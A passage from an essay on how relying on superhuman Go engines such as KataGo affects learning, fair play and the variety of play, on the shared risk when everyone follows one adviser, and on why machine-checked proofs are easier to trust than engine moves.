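That worry doesn't really apply to KataGo, which gains nothing when a student copies it. A better reply for Go is that masters taught differently from engines. Pupils could ask a master for reasons, hear another master disagree, and hope to beat them both one day, but no pupil will become stronger than KataGo.

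Others pointed out that the engine really does play well. A student who copies KataGo gets an excellent move, whereas a programmer who copies a language model may get code with hidden faults. This is a good reason to trust the engine's move, but not to ask for it during a practice game, because INSEAD's chess experiment showed that students who can ask for moves learn less.

The commenter hold my fish thinks using AI in a friendly game is wrong mainly because the opponent wanted to play a human and got an engine without being told, rather than because of disempowerment. This explains how cheating wrongs the opponent, but not whether the cheater also loses something.

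Vazquez Nuñez presents the essay as impressions rather than proof. A few confessions from one school show that people will hand over decisions they supposedly enjoy making, for no reward, but can't show how common this is. People may not do so entirely willingly, though. Many of the chess students who could ask for moves said afterwards that they would rather train without tips. According to Vazquez Nuñez, cameras also stopped almost all cheating in important online Go tournaments, although a determined cheat could easily have got round them. Many people apparently give in to the engine when it is available and don't mind much when it is taken away.

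A superhuman adviser is harder to take away outside games. A tournament can ban engines because its purpose is to find the best human player, but a company that bans a better adviser may lose business to one that doesn't. In this respect, the pressure to defer is probably stronger outside games than in Go.

### When everybody has the same adviser

Deference that makes sense for each person can still be risky for a group. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of making a bad decision. If they decide independently, about 10 of them go wrong, and hardly ever more than 20. If they all follow one adviser that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, usually nobody goes wrong, but one time in a hundred all 1,000 do. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. The risk of everyone being wrong at once hardly matters in a Go tournament, but it could matter a great deal if the 1,000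 people ran banks.

People who share an adviser are also less likely to notice its mistakes. Two professionals who have both studied with KataGo are in some ways like KataGo playing itself. If the engine misjudges a common opening, neither player tries the move that would punish the mistake. Professional openings have also become less varied, so fewer games test the alternatives.

Discussion doesn't necessarily bring out the missing view. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss the debates. In panels of similar judges, those in a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than those with a wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident beforehand. The reverse happened in diverse panels. A weighted vote gave the best result for groups of people, raising their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

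Engines leave room for different styles of play. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* suggests that they have even made more styles possible, because some unfashionable openings turn out to be surprisingly playable. Much of the narrowing must come from players who pick the engine's top choice from several nearly equal moves. A group that wants to keep variety could ask its members to choose among the good moves instead. It would lose very little on each move and have a better chance of finding out when the engine's top choice is wrong.

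### Why a proof is easier to trust than a move

In 2026, AI systems solved a number of famous open problems in mathematics, in many cases with proofs that a computer can check. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is correct even if nobody understands it, regardless of what kind of system wrote it or why. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually far easier than following the proof. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves formal statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaGo's moves came with no such check, so a player who couldn't explain one had to rely mainly on the engine's record.
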